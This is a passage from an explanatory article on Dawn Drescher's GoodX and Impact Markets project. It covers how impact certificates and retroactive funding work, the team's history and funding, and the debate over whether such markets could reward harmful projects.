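# Dawn Drescher, GoodX and the Impact Markets project

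## What is an impact market, and who would gain from one?

Dawn Drescher is a charity founder and former grantmaker in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Drescher and a small group of collaborators set up GoodX and its project Impact Markets, a web platform for testing whether investors could fund charitable projects early and collect from donors once the projects had succeeded. The team wrote in their short description, *Impact Markets*, that they wanted to bring the benefits of startup equity to nonprofits.

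An impact market resembles a prize contest in which outsiders can pay for an entrant's work in exchange for a share of any prize it wins. In an ordinary contest, entrants cover their own costs until the judging. The outsiders invest much as a venture capital firm funds a start-up early on, in the hope that a large company will one day buy it.

### How a project moves through the market

A retroactive funder ("retro funder" for short) is a donor who pays for charitable results after someone has achieved them. The retro funder first announces what sort of results it wants. A founder with a suitable plan then writes an impact certificate, a contract that defines one piece of charitable work and records who owns what share of the credit for it. A seed investor pays for the work and receives a share of the certificate. If the project fails, the investor loses the money and the retro funder owes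 nothing. If it succeeds, the retro funder buys the certificate from whoever holds it by then.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs its grants programme, gave a simple example in his post *Impact Markets*. A founder needs $1 million to end malaria in Senegal, and success would be worth $5 million to the Senegalese. Foundations turn the plan down. Investors with a background in biotechnology buy all the shares for $1 million, the plan works, and the foundations pay $5 million for a result they can now see. This makes the foundations' job easier, because judging whether a project worked takes less expertise than predicting whether it will.

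In Alexander's version, the foundations pay what the result is worth. Retro funders in the 2024 round of ACX Grants, Alexander's programme, used a cheaper rule, which *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* explains using the example of a conference. Suppose a fund would have given the organisers $20,000 in advance and thought the event had a 50% chance of going well. If the event succeeds, the fund pays $40,000, which is the ordinary grant scaled up to account for the risk that someone else took.

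Projects that need several investors can also fail to raise enough money. If a medicine factory costs $500,000 and investors buy only $400,000 of shares, they have paid for nothing. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander preferred Kickstarter's rule, under which each investor promises a sum and owes it only if the promises reach the full amount.

Drescher credited the initial inspiration to the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace. Christiano's *Certificates of impact* (2014) described investors who buy a certificate for vaccine research and resell it to a philanthropist interested in preventing malaria. The philanthropist would pay as much as, in hindsight, they would have spent on developing the vaccine themselves. In *USD10k of experimental EA funding*, Christiano and Grace then invited people to sell them certificates. *Impact purchase first round results* reports that the first round,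 in 2015, drew eight submissions, including research, translation, teaching and party planning. The buyers stressed that their evaluations were rough. Ben Kuhn sold half the impact of a literature review on donation matching and told readers to think of it as only half as much of a good deed as before. He had finished the review before he was paid, so the sale tested buying impact after the fact but not investing in work beforehand.

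### What makes a good certificate

Kuhn was half joking, but getting the parties to agree on what they are trading is a real difficulty. Drescher's team drafted rules for this with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. A certificate should be as clear and concrete as possible, and everyone who holds ordinary legal rights in whatever produced the impact should issue it together. The team also recommended that an owner be able to "consume" a certificate, taking it off the market for good, and that certificates work without changes to existing financial markets. They considered the first two rules crucial and were less sure about the others.

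A clear certificate might promise that Person A will publish a paper proving X within a given year, with Person B as coauthor. A offers half the impact for sale, B owns the other half, and A declares that there are no outside funders or conflicts of interest. A buyer can check every part of that. In the team's example of a vague certificate, the film superhero Hancock promises to use superpowers to do something for animal rights. Investors could not tell whether to price this like a corporate campaign or like handing out leaflets, and the wording would allow very harmful acts.

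Even a clearly worded certificate can leave ownership unsettled. In a third example, Eve will hand out 1,000 vegan leaflets at a London station over four months. Some of the people she converts may start leafleting and sell certificates of their own, whose claims would overlap with hers. Someone could also sell the same fundraising event twice under two descriptions. Once buyers have lost money on such overlaps, they will bid less for everything, so the team wanted strict wording from the start.

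Some credit cannot be transferred. As Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten, a biologist who invents a malaria drug gains a reputation for brilliance, but Harvard will not offer the department chair to whoever holds the certificate. One way around this is to sell only the credit for funding the work, so that the scientist keeps the credit for doing it. This makes little difference to the economics of the market, as long as the retro funder knows whom to pay.

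### When investor and funder can both gain

The team set out the condition for a deal in *Chaining Retroactive Funders*. It needs five quantities:

- B is the return that an investor could get elsewhere without risk over the same period. B = 1.1 stands for a 10% profit.
- c_f is the project's cost to the funder, including the grant, the hours of vetting and the risk to the funder's reputation if the vetting misses something.
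- c_i is the cost to the investor, who may save by buying in bulk or sharing staff between projects.
- p_f and p_i are the probabilities of success that the funder and the investor assign.

Write r_c = c_f / c_i for the investor's cost advantage and r_p = p_i / p_f for the investor's greater confidence. The investment is attractive when

r_c × r_p > B

A funder that makes grants in advance spends c_f on each attempt and needs 1 / p_f attempts, on average, to get one success, so it should pay up to c_f / p_f for a success that has already happened. If the funder pays that maximum, an investor who spends c_i and has probability p_i of success can expect to receive r_c × r_p times what they spent. This is the investor's best case, and the funder gains nothing. Any saving for the funder has to come out of the gap between r_c × r_p and B.

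Now suppose a charity has succeeded at something ten times out of ten and wants $1 million to do it again over the next year. The funder estimates a 99% chance of success and the investor estimates 99.5%. Costs are equal, so r_c is 1 and r_p is about 1.005. The funder will pay at most $1 million / 0.99, or roughly $1.01 million, which is a premium of about $10,000. An investor who could earn 10–30% elsewhere wants a premium of at least $100,000, so the two can't agree on a price.

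If the founder is untested, the project again costs $1 million and takes a year, but the funder gives it a 10% chance of success and the investor gives it 20%. The funder will pay up to $10 million for a success. At that price, the investor expects 20% of $10 million, or $2 million, from investing $1 million. Even an investor who could earn 30% elsewhere would accept any price above $6.5 million, so the two have a $3.5 million range to bargain over.

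The investor still loses everything four times out of five. Someone who backed ten independent projects like this would have about one chance in nine of seeing none succeed, so the trade suits investors who are wealthy or tolerate risk. It also depends on the investor's estimate being right. If the true chance of success was 10%, the investor on average breaks even at the top price of $10 million and loses 35 cents on the dollar at $6.5 million. In that case the funder gets a bargain at the expense of an overconfident investor, and overconfident investors soon leave the market.

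### Does the funder save nine grants in ten?

In *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, the team made the bolder claim that if only one in ten of a funder's grants succeeds, switching to retroactive payment would save the funder the money and vetting time spent on the other nine.

The claim about money does not hold as it stands. Ten grants of $1 million cost $10 million and yield one success. Investors who fund the same ten projects also spend $10 million, and must recover it from the one certificate they can sell. A retro funder who pays them ten times the cost of the successful project saves nothing compared with making the grants. If investors could earn a 10% return elsewhere, they would need $11 million, and the funder would do better to make the grants itself. The funder keeps its money invested for longer, but the investors give up the same growth, so if both can earn the same return, the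 benefit cancels out.

The gain has to come from somewhere else, and the most obvious candidate is better selection of projects. In Alexander's example on Astral Codex Ten, a quarter of malaria projects succeed and each project costs $1 million, so a foundation choosing for itself spends $4 million per success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million per success. Any price between $2 million and $4 million leaves both better off, and the whole surplus comes from the investor's better selection.

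Lower costs have the same effect. If investor and funder agree on the odds but the investor can get the project done for half the money, r_c is 2 and the figures are the same as for the untested founder. Vetting costs matter most for small grants, where checking the applicant can cost as much as the grant. Investors who take over the vetting still have to do the work, and they will want to be paid for it. Vetting costs less when the investor already knows the founder, or when a finished paper is easier to judge than a proposal.

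These conditions limit who would gain from an impact market. In *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally* (2023; GiveWiki was a later name for the team's platform), Drescher expected the market to suit speculative projects by teams the funder doesn't know, and projects too small to be worth a funder's attention. Researchers who live far from the funders, or who are better at research than at networking, stand to gain most. Projects with more than a 90% chance of success leave too little room for profit, though a very cautious funder might still pay extra to remove a 10% risk. Drescher also ruled out projects that need a lot of money at the outset.

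An impact market could even leave funders worse off. When everybody can see that a project is good, the first investor to buy its certificate profits without adding anything. Founders who keep shares can also raise the price. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave the example of an AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary six-figure engineer's salary but whose work foundations might value at $10 million a year. In a successful impact market, foundations might have to pay close to that for the same work. High rewards may draw talented people into charity, but money paid to them can't go to the beneficiaries, and Alexander was torn over whether founders should get rich this way.

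### The 500-fold estimate

The worked examples produce advantages of about two to one. The team's rough model of the whole system gave a median improvement of 500 times over ordinary grantmaking, with a range from 60 to 11,000. Drescher listed the six guesses behind it. The model multiplies most of them together, with the guesses about languages and social circles as the exceptions:

| Supposed source of improvement | Guessed multiplier |
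|---|---|
| More seed funding, partly from overoptimistic investors | 1–20 |
| Investors who reach across language barriers | 1–3 |
| Investors in different social circles | 1–10 |
| Economies of scale, such as shared servers or staff | 1–10 |
| A larger pool of talent, drawn by shares in certificates | 1–5 |
| Better research on priorities, done in the time that funders save | 1–10 |

Adding the geometric midpoints for languages and social circles and multiplying the sum by the other four gives about 490, so the headline figure is little more than the six guesses combined. No range goes below 1, so the model excludes the possibility that any of these changes could make matters worse. It also treats the six as separate gains that all arrive together, although reaching new languages and new social circles are surely often much the same thing.

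The first row, the oddest, draws on data Drescher had seen on prize contests that attracted up to 50 times the prize money in investment. Drescher inferred that the average investor must be badly calibrated, so the extra money for charity would come from investors' losses. The last row assumes that funders would use their spare hours to set much better priorities. Without these two rows, the midpoint falls to about 35. Drescher did not greatly trust the result either, mainly because multiplication easily produces big numbers. The model also leaves out rare disasters, including harmful projects that a market might reward.

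### Chains of funders and the cost of waiting

A retro funder could resell the impact it buys. In *Chaining Retroactive Funders* the team proposed that someone who may become rich could promise now to buy impact later from retro funders they trust. Their example is start-ups that produce cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. These start-ups need a lot of research on how to produce at scale, but can't yet afford it. They could commit a large part of the money they would make from going public to buying the impact of that research. Retro funders would then have a chance to resell the impact, and investors would have more reason to pay for the research today.

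A start-up can easily make this promise because it has to pay only if it gets rich, but that also makes the promise worth much less than its face value. If the company has one chance in ten of getting rich, a promise of $10 million is worth $1 million to a risk-neutral holder, before any allowance for delay. If one project in five fails between the first purchase and the second, the earlier buyer needs to receive 125% of the original price to break even. The team had suggested that the later buyer might pay 120%.

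The other cost is delay. In the team's idealised timeline for a scientific paper, it is clear within one to three years whether people are reading it, most of its value is apparent after ten, and expert opinion settles at around fifteen. A retro funder who waits longer gets more certainty, but the investor misses out on more of the returns they could have earned elsewhere.

The team calculated that an investor with twice the funder's hit rate, and a 30% annual return available elsewhere, could wait eight to nine years before the impact market stopped being worthwhile. That figure is too high. If i is the average seed investment, and vetting is assumed to cost as much as the grant, the investor spends 10i to get one success and sells it for 20i. The team worked out how long a single i would take to grow to the 10i of profit at 30%, which is just under nine years. But the investor has tied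 up 10i, which would grow to 20i in about 2.6 years. The team's own condition gives the same answer, since r_c × r_p is 2 and 1.3 raised to the power 2.6 is about 2.

So a retro funder dealing with such investors would have to buy the paper's certificates almost as soon as its success was visible, and at close to full price. If the investors could earn 10% elsewhere, the limit would rise to a little over seven years, but it would take ten for the paper to show most of its value. Anyone who held certificates until a cultured-meat company went public would probably be accepting less than a market return because they cared about the research. The team expected this, and placed investors and retro funders on a single spectrum of altruism.

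## Who founded GoodX and Impact Markets, and who paid for the work?

Drescher's profile page, *Dawn Drescher*, lists a master's degree in computer science, 16 years as a professional software engineer and, as of 2026, 16 years of involvement with charities. Before starting on impact markets, she ran two charities that raised money through events, music and art and made grants to groups working on animal rights and international development. She also founded EA Berlin, a local effective altruism group, and worked for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent future suffering on a very large scale. An earlier version of the profile also lists a few years of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

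Drescher appears as Denis Drescher in older documents about the project. Her entry in the *People directory* of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, lists her pronouns as "she or they" and lists Denis and Telofy as names she still goes by in some places.

### Four people, then three

The work started in June 2021, and for the next nine months the team thought almost entirely about what could go wrong. By spring 2022, when they had set out their plans in full, the team was Drescher, Dony Christie, Matt Brooks and Kenny Bambridge.

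Drescher seems to have written most of the theory. In *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, she calls Christie her cofounder and gives him 1% of the article's impact for reviewing the draft, keeping the rest. In 2022, Christie published the announcement of the team's first contest, a small trial in which they offered to buy the impact of forum posts, with Drescher and Brooks as coauthors. The three planned to judge the contest by combining their separate preferences. Drescher linked to a long list of topics she wanted to read about. Christie wanted to reward good posts that he couldn't have predicted, and under topics of interest he called his tastes "illegible".

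Christie also wrote one of the announcement's two explanations for newcomers, about a man who plants a tree and sells shares in the good deed as the tree grows. The people and animals who will enjoy the tree cannot pay for it now. Christie hoped an impact market would, in effect, let their money travel back in time to the planter.

The announcement does not list Bambridge as an author or judge, and around the same time the team described itself as Drescher, Christie and Brooks. The team did not explain the change. It is unclear how long Christie and Brooks stayed. By October 2023 Drescher was presenting the platform at conferences and referring to "my company". Her last listed post about the platform is from December 2023. She later worked on an AI product for mental health, and in 2026 she was looking for a job as a grantmaker.

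### A company that could pay dividends

During the 2022 contest, the team wrote that it was forming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Its purpose was to increase contributions to public goods by developing new market mechanisms. In October 2023, in a talk that she published as *AI Safety Impact Markets*, Drescher said that the team was a Delaware public benefit corporation and invited angel investors to get in touch. The team must have registered the company between those two dates.

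Drescher didn't give the company's name on either occasion, so GoodX, the organisation behind impactmarkets.io, may not have been registered under that name. There was no charity alongside the company. In April 2023 Drescher mentioned a nonprofit branch as a possibility, but she had no plans to set one up.

The project was designed to let charities sell shares in their impact, but it sought funding by offering ordinary shares in a company. Ordinary shares have the advantage that courts and investors already know how to deal with them. Manifund, a separate organisation that ran its own impact market trials, later recommended this route to charitable founders in general. Its history of those efforts, *What happened to impact markets*, argues that founders can get many of the benefits of an impact market by setting up a corporation. Small funders can then buy equity in it, and large funders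 can pay it for good results.

But the choice gave GoodX a conflict of interest, which a forum user named Ofer raised in a comment on the contest announcement. Ofer asked where the money would go if the team resold impact it had bought with a charitable grant. Drescher answered that it would go back to the company, which would spend it in line with its stated purpose. She compared this to a grant recipient selling old office furniture and keeping the proceeds.

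Ofer was not satisfied, because the company's shareholders might be able to receive dividends. The founders would have to decide whether to launch a market, whether to decentralise it, and whom to invite as a retro funder, and some of those decisions could make them a lot of money. Ofer wanted them to promise never to resell the certificates they bought.

Drescher replied that people already trust charities to act against their own interests. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, would have no reason to exist without malaria, yet donors trust it to do its best to eliminate the disease. She had also closed a charity that was very dear to her, after deciding that its programme wasn't the best available and finding that its bylaws didn't allow a better one.

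That is decent evidence about Drescher's character, but the comparisons are weak. A malaria charity's staff may lose their jobs if malaria disappears, but they hold no shares that could make them rich if they choose badly. Office furniture rarely gains value, whereas impact certificates are designed so that they can.

The team wrote that they wanted to be able to pay the rent and weren't trying to become wealthy. Christie thought it would probably be prudent not to sell the impact of work on impact markets for years or decades, and maybe forever. Drescher was open to a promise not to resell, but the contest rules kept the option of reselling.

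### The Future Fund regrant

Early in 2022 the team asked for $100,000 to pay for more of its members' time, including about 70% more of Drescher's. It also asked for between $10,000 and $1 million for experiments in buying impact. The team needed the first sum up front, but funders could commit the second without paying it in advance, as an impact market is supposed to allow. The team would then recommend purchases according to guidelines published beforehand.

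The only outside funding the team reported came through the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's regranting programme let chosen individuals decide where part of its money should go, and one of these regrantors recommended the team.

The contest announcement calls the money an investment, while *Chaining Retroactive Funders* calls it a grant. An investor in a company would normally get a stake and a claim on any profits, while a grantmaker would get neither. The team did not publish the amount or the regrantor's name in either document, so it is unclear how much of the $100,000 request the money covered. The contest's budget, including purchases by other interested funders, was about $10,000, the bottom of the range the team had asked for.

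FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund stopped operating. According to Drescher's April 2023 account, the team had spent several months on outreach and given talks at several conferences, but had found only two funders interested in buying impact, one of whom was Alexander. Both then lost most of their funding because it was tied to the Future Fund.

This money was for the market's buyers, and losing it left the platform with almost nobody to pay for successful projects. It is unclear whether the team received all of its own regrant before the collapse.

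### Was there an ACX grant?

There is little evidence that the project received a grant from ACX Grants, though the two are often associated. Alexander announced the programme's first winners in December 2021, in *ACX Grants Results*. He had planned to give away $250,000, which came from subscribers, wealthy patrons and the sale of a blog post as a digital collectible. Outside funders, including Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, added $1.3 million. Volunteers with relevant expertise read the 656 applications, and Alexander made the final decisions. The grants ranged from $1,000 to $150,000.

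Neither Drescher nor the project is on the list. Several winners appear only under initials, but their projects were on topics like plastic-eating beetles and neutrino physics. The 2024 winners' list doesn't name the team either. In 2025 Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications. *ACX Grants Results 2025* has no entry for Drescher, GoodX or GiveWiki, though it leaves out a few projects whose teams wanted to keep them secret.

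The lists don't settle the matter, because in 2021 Alexander also passed applications on to other funders:

- The Long-Term Future Fund, a grants programme within effective altruism, took over every application related to AI or to the rationalist and effective altruism communities. It had not made its decisions when Alexander announced the winners.
- Under "ACX Grants +", Alexander sent applications to rich individuals and foundations. Two projects were on track to get money this way, but he did not yet have permission to discuss them.
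- Under "ACX Grants ++", he planned to publish applications so that readers could support them directly. About 500 applicants agreed, and their proposals came to some 1,500 pages.

The team had been working for about half a year by then, so it could have applied. Any application would most likely have gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, which would have paid any resulting grant, though the recipients might reasonably have called it an ACX grant. But this is only a possible explanation for the association. The date, amount, purpose and route of an ACX grant to the team are undocumented, so it is safer to treat the grant as unconfirmed. Drescher did report that Alexander was interested in buying impact on the platform, which is different from paying the team.

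A second team is easy to confuse with this one. The 2021 list includes $20,000 for James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen to build a prediction market, where people bet on future events. This became Manifold, and Manifund grew out of it. Manifund's charitable entity received $500,000 from the Future Fund around April 2022, originally so that Manifold's traders could donate their winnings. When Alexander later wanted to try an impact market, he ran it with Manifund. ACX Grants therefore has a well-documented link to impact markets through Manifund, not through GoodX.

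### Collaborators and contacts

The team's closest outside collaborator was Cotton-Barratt, who worked with Drescher on the rules for writing certificates. Cotton-Barratt previewed the rules in a talk, *Impact Certificates and Impact Markets*, at Funding the Commons, a conference series about new ways to pay for public goods. The team helped prepare the talk. At the second conference, the team gave its own talk about the benefits and risks of impact markets and demonstrated an early auction prototype.

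Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised data storage, organised both conferences. This let the team present to people who were already experimenting with retroactive funding. There's no sign that the company funded the team or became a formal partner.

The team was also in touch with NPX Advisors, an American firm that was already running something close to an impact market. Under NPX's model, donors pledge money in advance but owe it to the investors only if the charity achieves the agreed result. Otherwise, the donors can use the money elsewhere. According to the team, NPX handled more money than the team did, but worked with very few funders, investors and charities.

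NPX also treated its certificates as debt, while Drescher's team thought of theirs as equity. A lender normally gets back no more than an agreed amount, but the team's certificates had no such cap, so their owners stood to gain far more from an extraordinary success. NPX's approach weakens that incentive but makes payments more predictable. The team considered it a viable way to test the idea, partly because NPX's participants knew a lot about financial markets. As far as the team reported, the two groups only exchanged information.

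Other people and organizations had even looser ties to the project. The team said that Sentience Research, the EA Hotel and the donation platform Giveth had been following the field with interest. In 2022 the team also planned to seek advice from Christiano, Alexander, Buterin, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, all of whom had expressed interest in impact markets.

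## Could the market reward harmful gambles?

Investors in an impact market can lose only the money they put in, because nobody can make the owner of a certificate pay for damage. A certificate for a project that caused a catastrophe therefore has a price of zero, the same as one for a project that did nothing. The harm has no such limit, so investors may profit from funding projects that make the world worse on average.

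Drescher called this the "distribution mismatch". The team compared it to a first-aid quiz that awards points for right answers but deducts none for wrong ones. Someone who ticks every box gets full marks, even though using every ticked treatment on a patient with a nosebleed might kill them.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrated the problem by giving his malaria project a dangerous side effect. The project still costs $1 million and creates $5 million of value, but it also has a 25% chance of giving people cancer and doing $100 million of harm. Its expected value is:

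$5 million − 0.25 × $100 million = −$20 million

(This counts the $5 million even when the side effect strikes, and leaves out the cost of the project.) A charity that did this sum would turn the project down. But in three cases out of four, retro funders see a country free of malaria and pay $5 million. In the fourth they pay nothing, so the investor expects:

0.75 × $5 million = $3.75 million

That is an excellent return on $1 million. The investor would still break even if the chance of disaster were 80%, at which point the project would do $75 million of harm on average.

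### The case against launching

In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), Ofer Givoli and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that this risk was hard to fix and that launching an impact market was a gamble of the same kind. Givoli had already objected to the company's possible dividends, while Cotton-Barratt had helped the team write its rules for certificates.

They were most worried about efforts to prevent human extinction and to expand the effective altruism movement. Such work can easily backfire, for example by drawing attention to dangerous information or intensifying competition between AI companies. In the discussion under the article, one of the two used OpenAI as a hypothetical example, without claiming that the company was harmful. Even if everyone in effective altruism had expected OpenAI to do more harm than good, investors who saw a 10% chance that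 a future retro funder would pay $1 billion for its certificates could still have bought them for about $100 million. The market would then have helped to create the company.

Commenters replied that ordinary investors also aren't personally liable for the damage their companies do. Limited liability exists partly to encourage people to start risky ventures. But a start-up usually has to keep growing to have much effect, and the people it hurts can sue. A leak from a virology lab can do permanent damage before anyone has judged whether the research succeeded.

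An impact market would also add projects that ordinary charitable funders had missed or turned down. Some would be good projects that the funders couldn't find or evaluate, and funding these is the gain the team hoped for. Others would be projects that funders had rejected as harmful, and the price of a certificate doesn't reliably separate the two.

Givoli and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that launching impact markets would do more harm than good at that point. They particularly opposed decentralised markets, which nobody could shut down. They wanted at least a weak consensus within effective altruism before any launch. They also wanted funders to pay for work on impact markets only in advance, so that the founders wouldn't be making a one-sided bet of their own. But they thought the idea had very high potential if someone could find a robust safeguard.

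The team's reply, *Going Forward*, which Drescher drafted, compared giving up on impact markets to giving up on self-driving cars because someone might tamper with street signs. Anyone with money and a Twitter following can already offer a prize for something dangerous, and long-running prize contests don't routinely cause catastrophes. The team's marketplace was an ordinary website they could switch off at any time. They had launched it before anyone asked for a consensus, but they agreed not to run another contest in July and to set up a working group on the risks.

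Drescher also compared the platform to a bazaar with good security. Thieves would take their stolen goods elsewhere, so opening the bazaar wouldn't increase theft. A commenter in the thread pointed out that this comparison was weak because there was no large "elsewhere", as nobody was yet paying retroactively for work on extinction risks on any significant scale. The team's defence works well for a small site that its owners watch closely, but less well if the site succeeds and others copy it without the security.

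### Extinction, opposed causes and threats

The team had identified several related problems before the critique appeared. For example, investors have little financial reason to care about extinction, because if a project ended civilisation, they couldn't have spent the money they lost anyway. They may also tell themselves that someone else would fund the project if they refused.

A market can also pay both sides of a conflict. One charity might protect a predator species while another protects its prey by making the predators infertile. Both could sell their certificates at a good price even though their effects cancel out. People with no retro funder to represent them may lose out. If impact markets had existed a few decades ago, opponents of nuclear power might have used them to promote coal, harming everyone who now has to live with climate change. Research into safer reactors would have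 met the opponents' concerns without this harm.

Finally, people could threaten harm to get paid for holding back. Someone might attack blockchains regularly, stop, and offer a certificate for the attacks that didn't happen. Drescher had heard, but not checked, that companies did something similar when the European Union introduced carbon trading by polluting more or exaggerating their emissions so that later cuts would look larger. The team worried less about this than about the other problems because extortionists can already target funders without a market.

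### The Impact Attribution Norm

The team's main answer was a definition of impact that it hoped every retro funder would adopt. In plain terms, version 0.3 of the Impact Attribution Norm asks for the following:

- **Count everyone.** Impact is what people with different values gain by compromising instead of working against each other. The interests of animals and future generations count too, so a seller can't pick one measure of success and ignore the harm done elsewhere.
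- **Look ahead.** An action has positive value only if it looked robustly good before anyone took it.
- **Follow custom on credit.** The credit goes to the people whom law and ordinary norms would hold responsible.
- **Compare with normal life.** Sellers can't claim credit for sparing the world something unusually terrible that they say they would otherwise have done.
- **Make the case.** Sellers have to argue that their project meets these conditions, and retro funders look for weaknesses in the argument.

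Under the norm, funders are also supposed to guess what absent parties would agree to. They do this by using the Kalai solution, a formula from bargaining theory, and assuming that people may cooperate even when they can't communicate. Drescher was unsure about the choice of formula but thought naming none would be worse.

For gambles, the crucial step is to value a project at its expected value beforehand or afterwards, whichever is lower. The team gave the analogy of a doctor who treats a mild headache with a drug that is 99% likely to kill the patient. Even if the patient survives and the headache goes away, the doctor has acted wrongly.

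In the malaria example, the value beforehand is −$20 million, and the value afterwards is $5 million if all goes well. The lower figure is −$20 million, so the retro funder pays nothing. It also pays nothing if the side effect occurs. The investor is therefore certain to lose $1 million and has no reason to fund the project.

Taken literally, however, this rule would also prevent many of the trades that impact markets are meant to enable. Suppose the untested founder's $1 million project would be worth $10 million if it succeeded, and the funder gives it a 10% chance of success while the investor gives it 20%. By the funder's estimate, the project was worth $1 million beforehand. If the funder pays only that much for a success, an investor who sees a 20% chance of being paid can expect to get back only $200,000 of the $1 million.

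The team also stated the norm more loosely: a project must look good both in advance and in hindsight to earn a positive price. Under this reading, a project qualifies based on its forecast but is paid based on its result. Long shots can be profitable again, but investors have little reason to make a qualifying project safer. With a 3% chance of disaster, the malaria project would have an expected value of $2 million, so it would qualify, and a success would earn the full $5 million. Removing the remaining risk would prevent $3 million of expected harm but add only $150,000 to the investor's expected payment.

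### Would funders follow the norm?

Suppose an investor in the original malaria project thinks there is a probability q that somebody will ignore the norm and pay $5 million for a success. The investor's expected payout is then $3.75 million × q, which exceeds the $1 million stake once q is above about 27%. So the norm prevents the investment only if investors are fairly confident that nobody will break it.

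Givoli and Cotton-Barratt doubted that funders would be careful to avoid rewarding harmful gambles. A rule like "buy impact that you like" is much easier to explain and spread than a more careful one. Careful funders also can't cancel out a careless one, because the price depends on whoever will pay the most. Betting against a harmful project's certificates doesn't solve this either. If the project has a 10% chance of producing certificates worth $1 million, they are worth $100,000 today, and anyone who bets on a lower price loses money on average.

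The team replied that the norm mostly spelled out what people in effective altruism already believed, that we should judge actions by their expected results. They also thought that few investors would put serious money into a project merely because a careless funder might turn up one day. This second point is a good one when the wait is long. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere, and who sees one chance in ten of finding a buyer after ten years, would need a payout of about 26 times the stake. But the critics were worried about projects that might transform the world, and those could plausibly offer a payout that large.

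Even a funder who wants to follow the norm has to work out, years later, how dangerous a successful project looked at the start. Hindsight makes this difficult, because the funder sees a healthy country and not the cancer epidemic that might have happened. In the 2023 FAQ, Drescher accepted that evaluators could make predictable mistakes of this kind, and that the danger grows with the time between launch and evaluation. She considered such disasters very unlikely and was confident that careful moderation could prevent them on the team's own platform.

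As one remedy, Phil Trammell suggested that founders register their certificates before starting work and open a prediction market on each project's value under the norm. A retro funder could then look up what people had thought before the outcome was known. Registration also stops people from claiming credit for luck, as in the team's example of someone who hides useless machines around the world, waits for a hurricane to change course, and then announces that the nearest machine diverted it. The prediction market is less reliable, because somebody eventually has to settle the bets, and traders who expect hindsight to sway the judge will bet accordingly.

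### Screening, exposés and deposits

The team's most practical safeguard was curation. They could check every certificate, admit only sellers they trusted, or restrict who could invest and act as a retro funder. Limiting the market to one field would make checking easier. A market for AI safety research, for example, would exclude terrorism, and its curators would need expertise in only one subject.

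But AI safety, on which the team later focused, is also a field where experts often disagree about whether a project helps or harms. In rules for ACX Grants that the wiki page *impact market* reproduces, Alexander instead planned to screen out AI safety and effective altruism community-building projects because he understood them to be especially dangerous in an impact market. He would also encourage retro funders not to buy anything that, judged beforehand, could have caused harm. Neither approach stops someone else from opening a market with looser rules. Drescher's example was a copycat site for grassroots nuclear fusion research, with hobbyists causing accidents in basements in crowded cities.

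The team proposed exposé certificates to help curators catch their mistakes. Anyone who showed that a listed project was harmful could sell the impact of the warning, much as software companies pay people who find security flaws. This would require a retro funder who cared about the health of the market, and people willing to criticise their colleagues in public. One of the two critics, in the discussion under their article, thought people usually avoid such criticism. A warning can also be dangerous, because it can tell people with bad intentions which experiment to look up.

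Commenters on the critique suggested requiring investors to put down a deposit, which they would forfeit if the project caused harm. In the malaria example, the investor expects a profit of $2.75 million and has a 25% chance of losing the deposit, so the deposit would have to be at least $11 million to make the investment unattractive. Few people who want to fund a $1 million project could afford that. Drescher preferred a variant in which sellers buy insurance, since insurers would then have a reason to investigate projects and refuse the dangerous ones. But the team had already recognised that no realistic deposit could cover the end of civilisation, and an insurer couldn't pay for that either.

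### The pot of money

All of these safeguards depend on responsible retro funders having enough money to influence the market. The team designed a shared pot in case those funders had too little. Investors would pay into the pot and tie each payment to a certificate. A jury of experts would later decide which projects had done good, and the pot would buy shares in those projects' certificates. Holders could sell the pot more shares if they owned more of the certificate and had paid more into the pot for it. Payments tied to failed projects would stay in the pot.

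The team tested this with an imaginary $1 million distribution of bed nets by the Against Malaria Foundation. The certificate's owners paid about $174,000 into the pot. If the jury rejected the project, they lost that money as well as their investment. If the jury approved it, they received about $1.86 million from the pot for their shares. Without outside donors, rewarding one success would take the payments from about ten failed projects of the same size.

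The team admitted that it took a while to find settings under which investors profited and the pot's size and bids still looked realistic. Even then, they had to assume that the main investor was certain the jury would approve, knew how much the pot would spend, and could see everyone else's payments before making its own. In practice, the pot would probably also have to make investors hold their certificates for about a year, to stop people from buying just before the jury's decision. That would further raise the profit investors needed.

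Drescher saw a possible advantage in this. If the market rarely made money, it would attract mainly people who cared about the projects, and the norm would have time to become established before profit-seekers arrived. But profit-seekers were supposed to supply much of the new seed funding, so the safer market would offer charities much less.

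## What did the platform do, and what came of it?

By March 2022, the team was publicly describing its first prototype, an auction contract on an Ethereum test network, where developers try out software using coins that have no value. The prototype was probably related to impactcerts.com, a site that a commenter on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* had helped build over a weekend at the ETH Denver hackathon.

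In this auction, the highest bidder always owned the certificate. Owners couldn't refuse to sell, every bid had to exceed the last by a set percentage, and the founder took a cut of each seller's profit. With the team's sample settings of a 10% raise and a 1% cut, someone who had paid $1,000 would have to give up the certificate for $1,100, and the founder would receive $1 of the $100 profit. That is little compared with the 10–30% of an ordinary certificate that founders and their collaborators might keep until the project had succeeded. The price could never fall, so bad news about a project could only stop the bidding. The contract also couldn't split a certificate between several owners.

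The team also planned a shared spreadsheet for people who didn't use blockchains. One sheet would list trades, a second would show who owned what, and a third would track prices. Buyers would pay sellers separately, and a trade would count once both had confirmed it. The team expected the spreadsheet to become slow and error-prone as it grew, and moved on to an ordinary web application, which it launched in May 2022.

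### The forum contest

The application's first live test was the contest for posts on the EA Forum, which had a budget of about $10,000. Authors could submit existing posts in May and write new ones until the end of June. For legal reasons, authors couldn't take money from investors in advance, so the contest was in effect an ordinary prize.

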